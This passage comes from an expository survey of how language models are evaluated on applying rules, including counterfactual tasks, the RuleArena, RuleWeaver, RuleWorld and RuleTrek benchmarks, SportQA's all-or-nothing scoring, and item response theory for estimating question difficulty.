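| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped in the altered version | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% |

The chess question has two possible answers, so 53.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 could identify where the swapped pieces stood but could barely use that information.

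Familiarity also affected scores on the altered tasks. Models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that models only recite, because most scores on altered tasks were above chance and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the altered ones.

An altered task may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) divides base-8 addition into three steps: convert the numbers to base 10, add them, and convert the result back. A model that works this way has more steps to get wrong than in ordinary addition. Wu and colleagues point out that a musician who recalls a tune in its usual key and then transposes it is in the same position.

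With 16 solved examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. So the score without examples greatly understated what the model could do, although base 9 remained harder.

### Habit or lack of understanding

People also make mistakes when a familiar rule changes. A British driver in France can know that cars keep to the right and still look the wrong way before crossing a junction. This mistake comes from habit and doesn't show that the driver misunderstands the rule. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that people can adapt to new conditions but may need more time to do it reliably.

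A model's wrong answers can help identify interference, because errors caused by habit should match the answers the usual rule would give. In KOR-Bench's fictional worlds, GPT-4o got 8% of the questions wrong when given the background text. It gave the real-world answer to 4.8% of the questions, which is 60% of its errors. If its errors were spread randomly over the three wrong options, that share would be about a third.

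*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports the same behaviour in models with additional training. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite standard problems by changing a central logical or mathematical rule. In the failures it describes in detail, fine-tuned models ignored the new rule and used the one they had memorised. Selected failures can show that this interference happens, but not how common it is.

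The offside rule from before 1925, which required three opponents instead of two, would make a good test. A tester could ask about the same attack under the present rule, the old rule, and an invented rule with the same structure for a made-up game. If a model succeeds with the present and invented rules but fails with the old one, habit is the likely cause. If it fails with both the old and invented rules, it probably has trouble applying any unfamiliar rule.

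A model may therefore fail on an altered rule because of interference rather than a lack of understanding, just as someone may be unable to use a concept they can define. Interference is a weaker defence in practical work, because tax rates and court rules change, and a model that has the new text but follows the old rule gives the wrong answer whatever the cause.

### Real regulations in full

LegalBench usually supplies one short rule, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant one. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) requires the model to find the relevant rules as well as apply them. Its prompts contain long sets of real regulations, up to about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its 816 questions cover American Airlines baggage fees, NBA player transfers, and US income tax. Each subject has three levels, and higher levels involve more bags, more teams and players,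 or more tax forms.

Zhou and colleagues graded the reasoning as well as the final answer. They measured what share of the necessary rules a model used, and how often it applied correctly the rules that it did use. GPT-4o extracted this information from the models' written answers, so these measures are approximate. The results for o1-preview, without exemplars, were:

| Subject and level | Necessary rules used | Rules applied correctly | Final answers correct |
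|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, level 1 | 88.8% | 96.8% | 54% |
| Baggage, level 3 | 85.5% | 95.8% | 21% |
| NBA, level 1 | 50.2% | – | 44% |
| NBA, level 3 | 41.5% | – | 24% |
| Tax, level 1 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 72% |
| Tax, level 3 | 97.6% | 91.4% | 19% |

When o1-preview used a rule on baggage-fee problems, it nearly always applied it correctly. It was more likely to leave a rule out. Models most often overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as the surcharge for an oversized bag. One omission or miscalculation can make the total wrong, so models can score low on problems that combine several rules even when they get most of the steps right.

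One bag in the study weighed 98 pounds and was slightly too large. The overweight fee was $200 and the oversize fee was $30, but only the higher fee applies under the regulations. A model found both fees but missed the rule about combining them and added them, getting $230. In the NBA questions, models also confused similar rules, such as two salary exceptions that apply to teams on different sides of the salary cap.

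Models given the rules therefore did not always recognise which ones were relevant, and adding irrelevant rules lowered accuracy further. Letting models write and run Python code helped considerably, which suggests that arithmetic caused some of the errors. One solved example also raised GPT-4o's score on the easiest baggage questions from 2% to 32%, and its use of the necessary rules from 61.6% to 88.5%. The example showed the model which regulations to use and how to combine them, while the regulations in the prompt stayed the same.

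## Scenarios with several steps, and how they are scored

In RuleArena's tax and baggage problems, a mistake in any step makes the total wrong, and the same is true of the final answer in most multi-hop questions. A low score on such questions could mean that a model cannot connect steps, that it often gets individual steps wrong, or that the scoring gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. To find out which, a tester has to check the steps as well as the final answer.

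### The compositionality gap

Someone who knows that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and that Boyne's birth year is 1971, can give the birth year of the book's author. Language models that have both facts sometimes can't. Press and colleagues documented this in the GPT-3 models in 2022, with questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and called it the compositionality gap. It is the share of combined questions that a model gets wrong, counting only the cases in which it answers each single-hop question correctly:

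gap = 1 − *c*/*h*

Here *h* is the number of cases in which the model answers every single-hop question correctly, and *c* is the number of those in which it also answers the combined question correctly. If a model knows both facts for 60 books but gives the right year for only 36 of them when asked the combined question, the gap is 40%. An ordinary multi-hop score would also count the books whose author the model didn't know.

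In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models using 100 examples from each of four tasks: translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country that contains a park, and giving the birth year of a book's author.

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
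| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Larger models did better, but the gains shrank with size, and Llama 3 didn't improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so they could name the author and then recall that person's birth year. This probably explains part of their advantage, though the exact cause of o4-mini's large gain is unclear because the model is proprietary. These models are now old, but the measure works for any model.

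### Right answers that skip a step

A model can also get a combined question right without working through its steps. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples asks for the capital of the country that contains Mount Rainier National Park. The intended steps are to identify the country as the United States and then name its capital, Washington, D.C. But Mount Rainier is in the state of Washington, so a model could get most of the answer just by associating the park with the word "Washington". Another example asks where the maker of the Toyota Alphard, a car, has its headquarters. The answer is Toyota, a Japanese city with the same name as the company, so a model can answer correctly by copying a word from the question.

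Khandelwal and Pavlick used a method called the logit lens to check whether a small version of Llama 3 takes the middle step. The method converts the model's hidden state at each layer into a ranking of possible words. If the model computes the author before the birth year, the author's name should rank high in some middle layer. On the Spanish task, the English opposite did appear before the translation. On a task about the birth years of film directors, they did not detect the director's name, even when the model gave the correct year.

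Accuracy across tasks was only weakly related to whether the middle answer appeared, so the direct route often works. The middle answer's appearance was more closely related to how the model represents the words. A model stores each word as a list of numbers, and for some tasks, adding one fixed list to the input's numbers gives roughly the numbers for the answer. The better such a shift fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the middle answer (*r*² = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in another form, but a second method gave similar results.

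A correct answer to a multi-hop question is therefore weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning. In the attack by Red 9, a model could associate a player running past the defence with offside and pick the right option without working out when to judge the player's position. A designer can test for this by changing the question so that the throw goes straight to Red 9, which reverses the decision but keeps most of the wording. The designer can also ask about the middle steps.

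### Chance and partial knowledge in SportQA

*SportQA* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes questions about the steps in its Level 3 multi-hop items. Each printed example has a main question and two sub-questions, and the model gets credit only if it answers all three correctly. The answer format makes this harder because each part has four options, of which one to four may be correct, giving 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible answers. A random guess among these has a 6.7% chance of being right on one part, compared with 25% on a Level 2 item.

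The earlier correction for guessing, (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), puts scores with different chance levels on the same scale. Applying it to GPT-4's scores on Level 2 and on the easy single-hop items of Level 3 nearly removes the difference between rules and simple scenarios:

| Prompt | Level 2, raw | Level 3, raw | Level 2, corrected | Level 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, chain of thought | 69.0% | 67.1% | 58.7% | 64.7% |
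| Five exemplars, answers only | 77.2% | 70.7% | 69.6% | 68.6% |
| Five exemplars, chain of thought | 78.8% | 73.6% | 71.8% | 71.7% |

The correction doesn't have this effect for every model. With five exemplars and chain of thought, GPT-3.5 still scored 13 points lower on the easy scenarios after correction, compared with 20 points lower before. GPT-4's score on hard single-hop items also stays about ten points below its Level 2 score. But the small raw drop from GPT-4's rule score to its score on easy scenarios isn't evidence that the scenarios were harder for it.

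The 6.7% figure assumes that a guesser treats all 15 answers as equally likely. In Xia and colleagues' five American football exemplars, nine of the 15 parts have exactly one correct option. If that were typical, a guesser who always chose just one option would be right 15% of the time. A model could learn to choose just one option from the exemplars.

The correction also does not account for partial knowledge. In one single-hop item, the model must choose the reasons a tennis player might keep rushing to the net after serving. Three are correct: the opponent handles low volleys badly, the player is strong at the net, and shorter rallies save energy. GPT-4 chose all three but added a fourth, intimidating the opponent, and scored zero. Of the wrong Level 3 answers that Xia and colleagues examined, 82.5% involved some failure to identify the full set of correct options. A model with the same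 knowledge would lose fewer points if it had to choose only the single best reason for each item.

### Three parts at once

All-or-nothing scoring across several parts lowers scores even if the parts are no harder than ordinary questions. A rough calculation, which is not in *SportQA*, estimates the effect. Suppose every multi-hop item has three parts, each part is as hard as a single-hop item of the same grade, and success on one part is independent of success on the others. The expected multi-hop score is then the single-hop score cubed. GPT-4 scored 73.58% on easy single-hop items, so its expected score on easy multi-hop items is 0.7358³, or 39.8%. Its measured score was 34.40%.

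Here is the same calculation for all the models and people tested. The models received five exemplars with chain of thought, and the people were student-athletes who specialised in the sport and had not reviewed the questions.

| Test-taker | Easy single-hop | Cubed | Easy multi-hop | Hard single-hop | Cubed | Hard multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | 26.72% | 1.9% | 9.20% | 32.38% | 3.4% | 8.79% |
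| PaLM 2 | 47.56% | 10.8% | 19.60% | 38.37% | 5.6% | 11.29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.34% | 10.0% | 23.60% | 45.30% | 9.3% | 14.64% |
| GPT-4 | 73.58% | 39.8% | 34.40% | 64.08% | 26.3% | 23.01% |
| Student-athletes | 96.63% | 90.2% | 94.90% | 96.02% | 88.5% | 91.84% |

For GPT-4, the scoring rule could account for 34 of the 39 points between easy single-hop and easy multi-hop items, and for all but three points of the drop on hard ones. The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each group has only about 245 test questions.

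The other rows show that the assumption of independence is wrong. Every score except GPT-4's was higher than the cube, and those of the three weaker models were much higher, as one would expect if the parts of an item tend to go right or wrong together. In one American football item about choosing a play on third down, the main question and one sub-question offer the same four plays and have the same answer, so the item has closer to two independent parts than three. If easy items had two independent parts, GPT-4's expected score on them would be 54.1%, and the scoring rule would explain only about half of its drop.

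GPT-4 may therefore have had some real trouble with multi-hop items, even though its score on them is close to the cube of its single-hop score. Scores for each part would settle the matter, but Xia and colleagues published only the totals. The totals do show that strict scoring exaggerates the gap between models and people. GPT-4 trailed the student-athletes by 23 points on easy single-hop items and by 61 points on easy multi-hop ones. Cubing the single-hop scores would by itself widen the gap to 50 points, because it lowers a score near 100% only a little and one near 70% a great deal.

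Strict scoring also magnifies any faults in the answer key. One item is about how officials would establish that an attacking player committed a holding foul. The key's answers include seeing a lineman block *without* grabbing an opponent's shirt or pads, which sounds like evidence that there was no foul. GPT-4 left that option out, which would have been enough for a zero on the whole item even without its other mistakes. It scored zero, although it classified eight of the 12 options across the item's three parts as the key does.

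### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

*RuleWeaver*, a benchmark from August 2026, gives credit for parts of a solution. To build it, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. Under one rule, a manufacturer who intends to change a process should get the client's written approval. A language model then complicated each rule in five rounds, for instance by adding a condition, an exception or a conflicting rule that takes priority. The finished rules average 71 words, up from 18.

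Each of the 96 scenarios needs five of these rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned how the conclusion of one rule would feed into another, wrote a fragment of story for each step, and merged the fragments into a scenario of about 750 words. The model under test receives the scenario, a question and 200 rules, and has to cite the rules it uses. Another model then grades the answer in three ways:

- **Rule recall** is the share of the five needed rules that the answer cites.
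- **Rule precision** is the share of the cited rules that the answer applies correctly.
- **The rubric score** is a total out of 100 for nine qualities of the answer, each worth all of its points or none.

If an answer cites eight rules, including four of the five it needs, and applies three correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 37.5%. Citing extra rules can only raise recall, but it usually lowers precision, so neither figure means much alone. These are some of the results when all five rules came from the same kind of document:

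| Model | Rule recall | Rule precision | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2% | 74.6% | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 48.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 72.9% | 55.1% | 32.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 48.3% | 61.6% | 27.7 |

Kimi-K2.6 found more of the needed rules than the other 10 models tested, but it often misapplied the rules it cited. In one failure, the rule was that unpaid fees accrue interest unless the parties have a written agreement to delay collection. The scenario contained only an email promising a draft, so interest was due. The model correctly identified that no agreement existed but concluded that interest could *not* accrue, which reverses the exception. Across all models, rules with exceptions were applied correctly least often, at 34.6%.

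GPT-5.5 had the highest rubric score in the study, 53.83 out of 100. Only 12 of the 100 points are for a final answer that follows from the reasoning, so the score doesn't measure the share of scenarios solved. Another 11 points are for citing rules in the right format and adding no outside facts, and these two qualities supplied about a quarter of the points that the average answer earned. Yu and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, so the scores are a poor guide to how the same models perform with reasoning on. The order at the top is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 runs from −5 to +16 points.

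Answers scored lowest on following the planned chain of dependencies, earning 14.2% of the available points. This may show that models lose track of earlier conclusions. In one scenario, the model worked out that a corrected disclosure made further notification unnecessary, but ignored this when it applied two later rules. But the grader can assess only what the answer contains, and an answer also loses these points if it reaches the right conclusion by another route or leaves obvious steps unstated.

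### More rules or longer chains

Every *RuleWeaver* scenario needs five rules, but some rules can apply independently, so the length of the longest chain of dependent steps varies. Average rubric scores fell from 68.1 for scenarios with a longest chain of two steps to 40.0 for three and 31.2 for four. But the correlation between chain length and score was only −0.29, so the high average for two steps probably comes from a few scenarios.

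RuleWorld, from some of the same researchers, controls the number of rules and the length of the chain separately. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, had a program generate 4.94 million rules about an invented world, so memory is no help. Single-rule questions need one rule. Parallel questions combine several unrelated sub-questions and need up to eight rules, while multi-hop questions need a chain of up to four steps. In one chain, a huge cat believes a medium duck:

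1. Any creature that another creature believes enters the royal court.
2. Any creature in the royal court becomes severely depressed.
3. Any severely depressed creature gets two eternal souls.
4. A medium duck starts with ten muddy livers and gets three more for each eternal soul it gains, so it ends up with 16.

With 1,000 rules in the prompt, written either in logical notation or in English, the two strongest models scored as follows:

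| Model and wording | Single rule | Parallel | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, logical notation | 98.0% | 85.9% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, English | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logical notation | 90.0% | 91.2% | 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% |

Accuracy changed little when questions needed more rules, but it fell sharply when the rules had to be applied in sequence. Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Parallel questions earn partial credit, so a model that gets three of four sub-answers right receives 75%, while a multi-hop question has a single answer that is right or wrong. If GPT-5.5 got each of four English sub-answers right 91.1% of the time, independently, it would get all four right 69% of the time. This is still well above 46.7%, so partial credit doesn't explain the whole difference.

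Chains also make the rules harder to find. The question about the duck mentions the cat and the livers but not the royal court, so the model can't look for the second rule until it has applied the first. When the prompt contained only the needed rules, three other models averaged between 74% and 90% across all the question types, far better than with 1,000 rules. Much of the apparent weakness in reasoning over long chains may be difficulty finding the rules.

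### Finding rules and using them

Yuan, Yu and colleagues designed RuleTrek to measure finding and using rules separately. Its 240 tasks place a model in a workspace with files such as spreadsheets, logs and messages, which it can search and analyse with code. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, give each task in three versions:

- **Identification:** the model gets the original rule documents and has to name the relevant rules and how they depend on each other.
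- **Deduction:** the model gets the relevant rules and their dependencies and has to solve the problem.
- **End-to-end:** the model gets the original documents and has to solve the problem.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest average on all three scores, with 62.5% for identification, 60.4% when given the rules and 55.3% without them. The identification score uses different criteria, so it can't be compared with the other two. Supplying the rules raised GPT-6.1-Sol's average by about five points and the averages of six other models by roughly four to eight.

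These gains are surprisingly small, given that Yuan and colleagues found that choosing the wrong rules was the earliest decisive error in 54.9% of GPT-6.1-Sol's end-to-end failures. If those attempts had contained no other errors, supplying the rules should have recovered about half of the lost points. Many of them would probably have failed at a later step anyway. In one game scenario, a protective ward disappears the first time it triggers. Qwen3.8-Flash found the rule but treated the ward as still active, which made every later event wrong.

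Yuan and colleagues report that scores fall as tasks involve more rules and longer chains. The average end-to-end score dropped from 76.5% on tasks with at most three rules to 23.6% on tasks with at least 14. Breaking the results down by subject makes this look less like an effect of length. These are GPT-6.1-Sol's scores, with the average number of rules per task and of links in the longest chain:

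| Subject | Rules | Links | Deduction | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 12.2 | 3.7 | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Games | 5.6 | 1.8 | 69.2% | 72.0% |
| Software policy | 7.7 | 2.8 | 68.0% | 59.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 7.1 | 1.6 | 56.8% | 47.8% |
| Procurement | 8.7 | 2.4 | 43.1% | 26.9% |
| PostgreSQL (a database system) | 13.9 | 4.1 | 25.2% | 25.5% |

Tax tasks have nearly as many steps as the PostgreSQL ones, yet GPT-6.1-Sol scored about 60 points higher on them. Tax may be more familiar, or its steps may be calculations that the model can do in code. Either way, the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty across subjects.

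RuleTrek's scoring also differs from RuleWeaver's. A grading model marks the final answer as 0 or 1 and multiplies this by a score for the reasoning, so a correct answer with reasoning worth 70% earns 70%, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Lucky answers with no supporting reasoning therefore score low. However, a sound solution with one arithmetic slip in it gets no credit, while RuleWeaver's rubric would give it credit. A score of 55 on one benchmark is therefore not comparable with a score of 54 on the other.

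### Scenarios and rubrics written by models

Long scenarios take a lot of work to write by hand, so both benchmarks use language models to write them. For RuleTrek, GPT-6-Astra did the writing, and people checked the rules, the fragments and each stage of merging. Two annotators then independently solved every finished task. Only 184 of the 240 tasks (76.7%) passed every check at first. After one round of revision, 228 passed, and the designers kept revising until all 240 did.

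The first review gave these pass rates for two of its five criteria:

- **A single correct answer:** 86.3%.
- **Real need for reasoning across files and rules, not just keyword matching:** 79.6%.

So about a fifth of the tasks did not at first require the reasoning that the benchmark is meant to test. Without this last round of checks, the benchmark would have included them, and a model could have scored well on them by using the shortcuts that the designers wanted to rule out.

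Model graders' scores are fairly consistent with people's. In RuleWeaver, the rank correlation between the grader's scores and a person's was between 0.76 and 0.84, depending on whose answers they were grading, while the correlation between two people was 0.94 or higher. RuleTrek's figures are similar. These correlations measure only whether the grader puts answers in the same order as a person does. A grader that gave every answer 15 points less than a person did would still have a perfect correlation. The correlations are therefore better evidence for the rankings than for a claim that the best model earns about half the points.

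The human graders of RuleWeaver also used the same rubrics as the model grader. Agreement between the humans and the model shows that the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the reference chain of reasoning is right or the only good one. Grader models from other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order on both benchmarks, so it is unlikely that a grader favoured models from its own company. Scenarios written by GPT-6-Astra could still suit other OpenAI models.

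RuleWorld avoids most of these problems because a program computes its answers, but those answers can still be disputed. One model's reasoning correctly reached the duck's two eternal souls but stopped at ten livers. Its stated reason was that the last rule applies to a duck that "gains" a soul, while this duck "gets" two, and that the rules should be read strictly. Yu and colleagues count this as a reasoning error. They are right in everyday English, but RuleWorld's rules are arbitrary (being believed by a cat leads to depression, for example), so a literal reading is not obviously unreasonable.

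## Whether higher levels are harder, and for whom

The RuleTrek scores suggest that counting steps is a poor way to predict which questions a model will miss. A question that is hard for people may be easy for language models, so the only sure way to find out how hard it is for a group is to test that group.

### Three ways to grade difficulty

Some designers judge difficulty themselves, as SportQA did when it divided scenarios into easy and hard. Exam boards give questions to students and count the errors, and researchers can do the same with models. These methods could give different results for the offside question about 1925. A designer would put it on the lowest level because it needs only one fact. Most football fans would probably get it wrong, but a model trained on encyclopedias may well get it right.

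Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found real cases of disagreement between labels and models. They collected results for thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and divided each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by their difficulty for models. These four questions ended up at the opposite end from their labels:

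| Question | Label | Difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it the way it is already going? | Third grade | Hardest tenth |
| How many voters must a poll include for a 2.5-point margin of error? | High school | Hardest tenth |
| What harm can a dam do to a river? | Eighth grade | Easiest tenth |
| What distinguishes high-power impulse magnetron sputtering, a way of making thin films? | Postgraduate | Easiest tenth |

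The answer options help explain two of these results. The formula for the poll gives 1,536.64 people, so the pollster needs 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. In the postgraduate question, the correct option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", which a reader could match to the word "impulse" without knowing anything about thin films. It is less clear why large models such as Llama 3 70B missed the question about the ball, since the ball just speeds up.

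### Item response theory

A raw error rate depends on who took the test. A question that 40% of weak models miss may be easier than one that 30% of strong models miss. Item response theory, which testing organisations use for standard exams, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

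P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the item separates test-takers with ability just below *b* from those just above it. A program looks for the values that best fit a table of right and wrong answers.

Suppose the 1925 question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 0.5, while the question about Red 9's attack has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2. These numbers are invented, but they show that two models can disagree about which question is harder:

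| Model's ability | 1925 question | Red 9 question |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% |

For the weakest model, −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, and multiplying by the discrimination of 2 gives −5. Its chance of answering the Red 9 question correctly is therefore 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. For the strongest model, Red 9 is the easier question. Differences in discrimination are one possible reason SportQA's first two levels came out in a different order for Llama2-13b and GPT-4.

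The formula does not account for guessing. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer, and with a minimum of 25%, the weakest model's chance on the Red 9 question rises to about 26%. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. If every model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as raw error rates do, so its main advantages are a common scale and the ability to handle missing results.

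Kordi and colleagues chose the Rasch model because the more complex versions gave strange results. One version allowed even the best language models to have less than a 100% chance of answering a question correctly, and it put questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

### Testing the order of levels

A researcher can test whether a benchmark's levels are in the right order by estimating the difficulty of each item and comparing the distribution of difficulties at each level. Suppose the difficulties at two levels are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the upper level's average is 0.5 higher. A random upper-level item is then harder than a random lower-level item only 64% of the time. The levels are in the right order on average, but they overlap so much that an item's level is of little use in predicting its difficulty.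 If the averages were 2 units apart, the upper-level item would be harder 92% of the time.

The items also need the same format and scoring rule, because item response theory can't remove the effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

Kordi and colleagues found heavy overlap in difficulty between school levels. Questions from each grade in ARC's Challenge Set were spread fairly evenly across ten difficulty groups, and so were MMLU-Pro's high school and college questions. Bloom levels and expert ratings for the ARC questions were only weakly related to difficulty for models.

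The number of reasoning steps predicted difficulty better on GSM8K's word problems, with a rank correlation of 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the correlation was −0.08. But the MATH sample included only problems from the benchmark's hardest level, and ARC's Challenge Set leaves out questions that two simple programs could answer. Labels usually predict less within a narrow range of difficulty, so they might predict better on the full sets.

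Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, started from measured difficulty and looked for what the hard questions had in common. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro groups of easy and hard questions, asked it to suggest explanations, and tested the explanations on questions it had not seen.

On GSM8K, with difficulties estimated from 5,000 models, questions whose intermediate results feed into later calculations were 1.5 units harder on average. Under the Rasch model, that would lower a 90% chance of success to 67%. Questions with a faulty reference answer were 3.7 units harder, enough to lower a 90% chance to 18%. The second estimate is rough because it rests on at most 13 questions, but it shows that a level could look much harder just because more of its reference answers are wrong.

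When Cui and colleagues edited questions to add or remove a feature they had identified, difficulty tended to change in the expected direction. This is better evidence that the feature causes the difficulty than a correlation would be.

### Several abilities in one score

The formulas above assume that a single ability explains every answer. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), from a research institute in Seattle, drops that assumption. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a question can depend on several abilities. With two abilities, the usual formula is

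P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*)))

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability, and *d* makes it harder or easier overall. A high value for one ability can make up for a low value for the other.

Ai2 analyzed results from 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what each benchmark was meant to test. It found two main dimensions, which it identified as general reasoning and safety. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers commonly group with safety benchmarks, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and almost not at all with safety. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, is meant to reveal stereotypes about age, but a model can also get it wrong by losing track of who did what.

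MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH all aligned with general reasoning, and no separate dimension for factual knowledge appeared. This doesn't show that recall and reasoning are the same ability. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a set of safety tests, so the largest contrast in the data was likely between safety and everything else. Ai2 says a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. Running the method only on fact, rule and scenario questions in the same format would be a better test of a three-level design.

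BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would answer a held-out question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions that assumed the model would do as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. The method can also shorten tests, since 10% of the questions gave nearly the same estimates of the models' abilities as the full set. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, other researchers have reduced six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 questions, and a method called Fluid Benchmarking chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers.

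### Whether human difficulty predicts model difficulty

Evidence from 2024 suggested that models tended to struggle with the same questions as people. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing tasks. For each task they chose a measure of difficulty, such as the number of carried digits in a sum, and used a study of human participants to convert it into the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a 16-letter anagram scored 97.

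Models generally made more errors as questions got harder for humans, but they also failed some very easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, so a person who saw it solve a hard problem could not assume it would solve an easy one.

Later results on exam questions show a weaker relationship. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared 21 models with data from real students. More than 300 medical students had answered each of the medical questions, for example. The last two columns give the share of questions that over 90% of the models answered correctly:

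| Exam | Rank correlation | All questions | Hardest third for students |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

On the medical exam, the questions that students found hardest were almost as likely as the rest to be easy for nearly all the models. The correlation between human and model difficulty was low partly because the models made few errors, which left little information for ranking the questions. On SAT mathematics, human difficulty mattered more, but nearly a third of the questions hardest for humans were easy for almost every model.

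Questions that were easy for students but that most models failed made up at most 1.3% of any exam. This looks like progress since 2024, although the earlier tasks were different and some of the earlier models were much weaker.

Studies of other material found similar correlations. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and their difficulty for 35 models. A pairwise measure in the same study implies that the problem people rated harder was also harder for the models in roughly 62% of pairs. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports correlations of 0.28 to 0.42 on word puzzles that 10,000 people had attempted.

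Li and colleagues gave language models questions with their answers and asked how hard each question would be for students. The models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty, and GPT-5, at 0.34, did worse than the older GPT-4.1, at 0.44. Benchmark difficulty labels that come from a language model may therefore be a poor guide to human difficulty, even when the model can answer the question.

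### Rating each question on several scales

A single difficulty number can't show why a question is hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each question on 18 demand scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical and spatial reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it.

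On these scales, the 1925 question would score low on logical reasoning but might need quite specialised knowledge. The Red 9 question would need more logical and spatial reasoning, and more time. The volume scale is useful for the multi-part items discussed earlier. For example, ten simple sums rate higher than one sum on volume but the same on quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, using written descriptions and three examples for each level. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings five people had agreed on. The ratings also showed that some benchmarks test more than they were meant to. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other scales.

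A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3. Its accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that adding many copies of the hardest ones would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

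To predict success on individual questions, they trained a program for each model on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored it by the probability that it rates a question the model got right as more promising than one the model got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5. The table compares it with a language model that they trained to make the same predictions from the text of the question:

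| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Question text |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The advantage of the ratings is clearest on new benchmarks, where a prediction would be most useful. But the ratings were less successful for reasoning models. Their score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough to challenge such models.

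### How deep a model's knowledge goes

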